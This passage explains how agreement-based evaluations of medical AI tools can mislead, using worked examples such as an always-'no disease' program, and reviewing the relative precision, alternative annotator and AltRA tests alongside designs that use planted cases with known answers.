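Suppose the physicians found five false matches in the sample, and again found that 36 mismatches were really the same. The estimate would be 405 − 20 + 36, or 421 of 500 (84%). Five false matches in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%, so agreement could be from 79% to 86%, a range that doesn't include 88%. If the physicians found no false matches, the true rate could still be almost 4%, but agreement would then be at least 85%.

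The physicians would have to read 195 pairs instead of 97, which is not much work for a study meant to support an AI that practises without supervision. They could also rate each diagnosis against the patient's history, as the adjudicators did at Cedars-Sinai, to find the pairs in which both diagnoses were wrong.

Utah could use the same approach for renewals. A second physician would read a random sample of the first physician's approvals as well as the refusals, without knowing what the AI or the first physician had decided. If the two physicians apply the same standards, the second should want more information on about one approval in 15.

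## Comparing a tool with the range of specialists' answers

An agreement rate of 80% can be poor for one task and excellent for another, depending on how often specialists agree with each other. Mermel and two colleagues at Google Health, Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen and Yun Liu, accept two kinds of reference standard: a gold standard that doctors widely agree on or, if there is none, a substitute that correlates closely with what happens to patients. A developer who has neither can still compare the tool's agreement rate with the specialists' own, and argue like this:

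1. Two specialists agree with each other on a certain share of cases.
2. The tool agrees with specialists on at least the same share.
3. The tool is therefore as good as a specialist.

The conclusion follows only if the two agreement rates come from comparable pairs, the test cases resemble those seen in practice, the tool's mistakes do no more harm than the specialists', and specialists agree because they are right.

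### What the argument assumes

Researchers often compare unlike pairs by accident, such as a tool with a majority vote and one specialist with another. Suppose three specialists and a tool each correctly classify 80% of cases as ill or well, and make their mistakes independently. Two of the specialists agree on 68% of cases. The tool agrees with the majority vote of the three on 74%, because the vote is right more often than any single specialist. A developer who compared 74% with 68% would wrongly conclude that the tool was better than the specialists. Even a tool that was right on only 73% of cases would agree with the majority vote on 68%.

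Researchers make the opposite mistake, which favours the specialists, if they compare each specialist with a majority vote that includes that specialist's own answer. The specialists' agreement is then 84%, and the equally skilled tool looks ten points worse. A commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (2025), criticises a study that instead gave the AI a vote. When the radiologists were evenly split, the AI's vote could decide the "right" answer, and the study would then count the AI as correct.

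An unrealistic mix of cases can hide a large difference between a tool and specialists. Suppose specialists agree with each other on 80% of hard cases and 98% of easy ones, and a tool agrees with them on 50% of hard cases and 98% of easy ones. If half the test cases are hard, the specialists' rate is 89% and the tool's is 74%. If only one case in twenty is hard, the rates are 97.1% and 95.6%, which most readers would call equal.

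Equal agreement rates also don't show whether the disagreements are equally harmful. Two dermatologists might disagree on 10 moles in 100, all harmless, because one considers them slightly more atypical than the other does. A tool could disagree with each dermatologist on 10 melanomas in 100 moles and have the same 90% agreement rate.

Specialists can also agree and be wrong. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (2026), a review of AI advice to hospital tumour boards, warns that neither agreement nor disagreement with a board establishes whether the advice is valid. In several of the studies, a board rejected a program's guideline-based advice for good reasons that the program hadn't been given, such as the patient's other illnesses. The reviewers would use agreement to compare programs and to find where programs and doctors differ, but not to measure the programs' clinical value.

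### Relative precision and recall

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, turn the comparison with specialists into a single ratio. Their tools and physicians each read a conversation between a patient and a doctor and write down up to three possible diagnoses. For any two readers, the researchers calculate two figures from the first *k* diagnoses on each list:

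- Pairwise recall, *R*, is the share of conversations in which at least one diagnosis appears on both lists.
- Pairwise precision, *P*, is the average share of the *k* × *k* possible pairings of diagnoses that match.

When *k* is 1, both are the ordinary concordance rate. The researchers then divide the tool's agreement with the physicians by the physicians' agreement with one another:

relative precision = ((1 − *H*) × max *P*ₐ + *H* × mean *P*ₐ) / ((1 − *H*) × min *P*ₑ + *H* × mean *P*ₑ)

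*P*ₐ is the tool's precision with each physician in turn, and *P*ₑ is the precision between each pair of physicians. Relative recall uses the same formula with *R* in place of *P*. *H* is a "hardness" setting between 0 and 1. At the strict setting, *H* = 1, the formula compares the average of *P*ₐ with the average of *P*ₑ, and a result above 1 means that the tool agrees with the physicians more, on average, than they agree with one another. At the lenient setting, *H* = 0, it compares the tool's best match with any physician to the worst match between any two physicians.

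One unusual physician can make the lenient setting very easy. Suppose six of seven physicians agree with each other on 80% of cases, and the seventh agrees with each of them on 40%. A tool that agrees with each of the seven on 45% scores 45/40, or 1.13. The physicians' average agreement with each other is 68.6%, so the same tool scores 0.66 at the strict setting. Adding physicians to the panel never lowers the lenient score and may raise it, because each new one can raise the maximum or lower the minimum.

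Kopanichuk and colleagues used 360 conversations. In half, one expert played a patient with a chosen disease and another played the doctor. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model asked the questions. Seven resident physicians, who are doctors still in training, diagnosed every case from the text. The researchers tested eight language models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These are four of the results:

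| Model | Relative precision, first diagnosis (strict) | Relative recall, three diagnoses (strict) | Above 1 at the lenient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 | Both measures |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 | Both measures |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 | Both measures |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 | Precision only |

All eight models passed the lenient test on the first diagnosis, including three that agreed with the physicians 12% less than the physicians agreed with one another. The strict ratios separate the models better, but they don't show how high the agreement was. A ratio of 1.15 could come from agreement rates of 92% and 80%, or of 23% and 20%.

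Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that the best models can be more consistent than human experts, but their study supports a narrower claim, that DeepSeek-V3's answers were closer to the typical trainee's than the trainees' were to one another's. Part of that lead may come from the rule for a match. A separate program compared the diagnoses, and its criteria counted two as the same if one was a more specific version of the other, so a model that tends to give broad answers would match more physicians. The program also made mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it matched pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the womb and nearby organs, with interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition. Its accuracy was 98%, but the published figures imply that only about one pair in ten was a true match, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 90% of the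 time.

The researchers also prefer their ratios to Cohen's kappa because kappa normally uses only the first diagnosis and treats closely related diseases as a complete mismatch. Both objections are reasonable for free-text diagnoses. The researchers add that kappa did not separate the best model from the physicians, since its values for the two kinds of pair overlapped completely. That could be a weakness of kappa, but the values would also overlap if the model was about as consistent with the physicians as they were with each other.

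### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who label large collections of text or images face the same question, whether a language model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each case, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the person set aside.
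3. Count how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Use a statistical test to check that the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Setting one person aside solves the problem of unlike pairs, because the researchers compare the model and the person with exactly the same colleagues.

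The margin ε reflects that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are online crowd workers, 0.15 for trained staff and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. With a margin of 0.2, a model can pass even if the expert is closer to the other experts in 30% of cases and the model is closer in only 15%. Allowing a larger margin for more expensive people makes sense for labelling restaurant reviews, but in a clinic it would make the test easier to pass where specialists are scarce and patients have the most to lose. Calderon and colleagues let researchers choose another margin if they justify it, for example by how serious a mistake would be, and suggest requiring more wins in high-stakes fields.

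One of the ten datasets consists of skin lesions, which six undergraduates scored for features such as asymmetry, border irregularity and number of colours. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, beat all six students overall, and GPT-4o beat none. All the models passed on the colour features but struggled with shape. A pass here means that a model can replace an undergraduate for this task, as the study did not compare the models with dermatologists.

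Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the answers are categories, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the panel's majority answer. A model would therefore lose points for finding a tumour that the whole panel had missed.

### A program that always answers "no disease"

A useless program can agree with specialists more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Each specialist detects it in 70% of ill people and correctly clears 90% of well people, and specialists make their mistakes independently. Two specialists then agree on

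0.1 × (0.7² + 0.3²) + 0.9 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.058 + 0.738 = 79.6% of patients.

A program that always answers "no disease" agrees with a specialist whenever the specialist says the same, which happens for

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 84% of patients.

The program passes the test because it agrees with specialists as well as they agree with each other, but it misses every ill patient. Its relative precision at the strict setting would be 0.84 / 0.796, or 1.06.

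| Compared with one specialist | Another specialist | Always "no disease" | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 79.6% | 84% | 88% |
| Positive percent agreement | 36% | 0% | 44% |
| Negative percent agreement | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Ill patients found, of every 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The program's kappa and positive percent agreement are both zero, which exposes it immediately.

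More generally, if specialists call cases positive equally often but confirm fewer than half of each other's positive answers, a program that always answers "no" agrees with them better than they agree with each other. This occurs with real specialists. The votes of the five CheXpert radiologists on enlarged hearts, described earlier, imply that pairs of panel members agreed on an average of 67.3% of the X-rays. A program that never reported an enlarged heart would have agreed with the average member on 68.0%.

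The always-negative program also passes the alternative annotator test. With three specialists like those in the example, the specialist set aside agrees with the other two better than the program does in only 3.5% of cases, those where all three say "disease". The program agrees better in 7.9%, where only the specialist set aside says "disease". The rest are ties, so the program does at least as well as the specialist in 96.5% of cases. With the margin the test allows for experts, 100 cases would easily be enough for the program to pass.

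Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. Mistral, a small model that gave the top score about as often as people did, passed on factual consistency, while better models that gave it only about 30% of the time did not.

They propose weighting each case by how rare its majority answer is, so that "disease" and "no disease" count equally. In the example, this gives the specialists a lead of 6 points, or 0.06, over the always-negative program if the researchers assign split votes at random. That lead is smaller than the margin of 0.2 they suggest for experts, so with a few hundred cases the program would very probably still pass. It would fail with a margin of 0.05.

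#### A version that allows for chance

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace percent agreement with a measure that allows for agreement by chance. They draw three people's answers for each case and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. Then they replace one of the three answers with the model's and calculate alpha again. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the gap between the people's alpha and perfect agreement. They repeat this on many random samples of the cases to allow for luck.

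In the example, alpha is 0.24 for three specialists, so it may fall by at most 0.076. When the always-negative program replaces one of them, alpha drops to 0.08, so the program fails. A perfect tool would raise alpha to 0.39 and pass.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on everyday photographs with known contents, which people named correctly 94% of the time on average. Of 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method, nine were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people mostly make different mistakes, but weaker evidence that it works on medical images, where specialists often make the same mistake.

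The researchers also simulated a bias towards a particular wrong answer. Models that were better than the people passed 100% of the time if they shared the bias and 91% of the time if they didn't. A tool trained on specialists' labels may gain the same small advantage. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people.

### The more specialists disagree, the lower the bar

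The next table compares one tool with four groups of specialists. The tool is right on 75% of cases, whether the patient is ill or well, and all mistakes are independent.

| Specialists' accuracy | 95% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists agree | 90.5% | 68% | 58% | 52% |
| The tool agrees with a specialist | 72.5% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The tool's score rises above 1 because the specialists get worse. A developer who wanted a good result could choose a task that specialists find very difficult, or recruit inexperienced specialists. Calderon and colleagues warn against deliberately using weak human labellers, and ask researchers to report who the labellers were and how well they agreed.

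Allowing for chance doesn't remove the problem. The test by Omar and colleagues permits a fall of 0.01 when people's alpha is 0.9, and 0.08 when it is 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when people's alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They advise using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2, and reporting alpha next to the result. The specialists in the always-negative example have an alpha of 0.24, just above that minimum.

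How much a low standard matters depends on why the specialists disagree. If the cases lack information, a tool that matches the specialists may be doing as well as anyone can, but if the specialists are tired or badly trained, it has only matched poor work.

### When no better standard exists

Defenders of these comparisons can reply that some tasks leave no alternative. Calderon and colleagues designed their test for tasks without verified answers, which include some medical tasks, such as estimating skeletal age. A hospital choosing between a tool and another radiologist also needs to know which would fit in better with its existing staff, and an agreement test addresses this directly.

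This is a good reason to run the comparison, but it supports only the claim that the tool could replace one specialist in a group like the one tested. Replacing several specialists with the same tool can reduce the number of ill patients found. If two specialists each find 70% of ill patients independently, and the hospital follows up anyone whom either of them flags, the hospital finds 91%. If a tool that also finds 70% replaces both, the hospital finds only 70%, because the tool misses the same patients both times.

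Even without a perfect standard, researchers can learn more from the comparison by scoring the tool and ordinary specialists against the same independent panel, separately for positive and negative cases. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (2026) did this for an eye disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Two senior graders decided whether the disease was active, and the researchers compared both the AI's and the clinic's routine decisions with their judgment.

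| | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 85.5% |
| Sensitivity | 86.2% | 77.2% |
| Specificity | 98.3% | 90.4% |

The AI's accuracy of 85.5% doesn't by itself show how much better the clinicians did. The AI missed 23% of active cases, compared with the clinicians' 14%, and raised false alarms in 9.6% of inactive cases, compared with their 1.7%.

Researchers should also score clear cases separately. The specialists who decide which cases are clear must not be the ones compared with the tool, because they would agree on every clear case by definition. The study that compared AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays avoided this by using three radiologists who had not set the labels. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* (2026) proposes a similar design for measuring the curvature of the penis during surgery on a birth defect. Three urologists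 would measure each photograph without seeing the results of the other urologists, the AI or the surgeon, and the median would be the reference. Researchers would flag cases on which the three differed by more than about 10 degrees and check how much these affected the result. They would also compare the AI's consistency with that of the surgeon's estimate in the operating theatre.

The most direct check is to mix cases with known answers in with the ordinary ones, without telling the readers which they are. Breast screening has a scheme of this kind, PERFORMS, which assesses how well people read mammograms. Radiology Business reports that researchers gave its set of 120 examinations to an AI program and compared the program with 552 human readers. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the program reached 91% and 77%. Some of that similarity is built in, because the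 researchers had set the program's threshold to match the average reader, but the result still measures how many cancers the program found rather than how often it agreed with the readers.

Kopanichuk and colleagues had the data for such a check. In half of their conversations, the expert playing the patient knew which disease the patient was supposed to have. Scoring the models and the seven physicians against those diseases would have shown who was right more often, at least for scripted patients, but they reported only how much the models and physicians agreed.

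A few planted cases are enough to catch a gross failure. Among 20 patients known to be ill, the specialists in the always-negative example would each flag about 14, and the program would flag none. Smaller differences take many more cases to detect. To distinguish a tool that finds 60% of ill patients from specialists who find 70%, researchers would need roughly 350 planted ill patients for the tool and 350 for the specialists, or fewer if both assessed the same patients. The planted cases must also resemble real ones. A 3D-printed model for the curvature measurement has an exactly known angle, but it doesn't look like a patient in surgery, so a tool could measure it perfectly and still do badly in the operating theatre.
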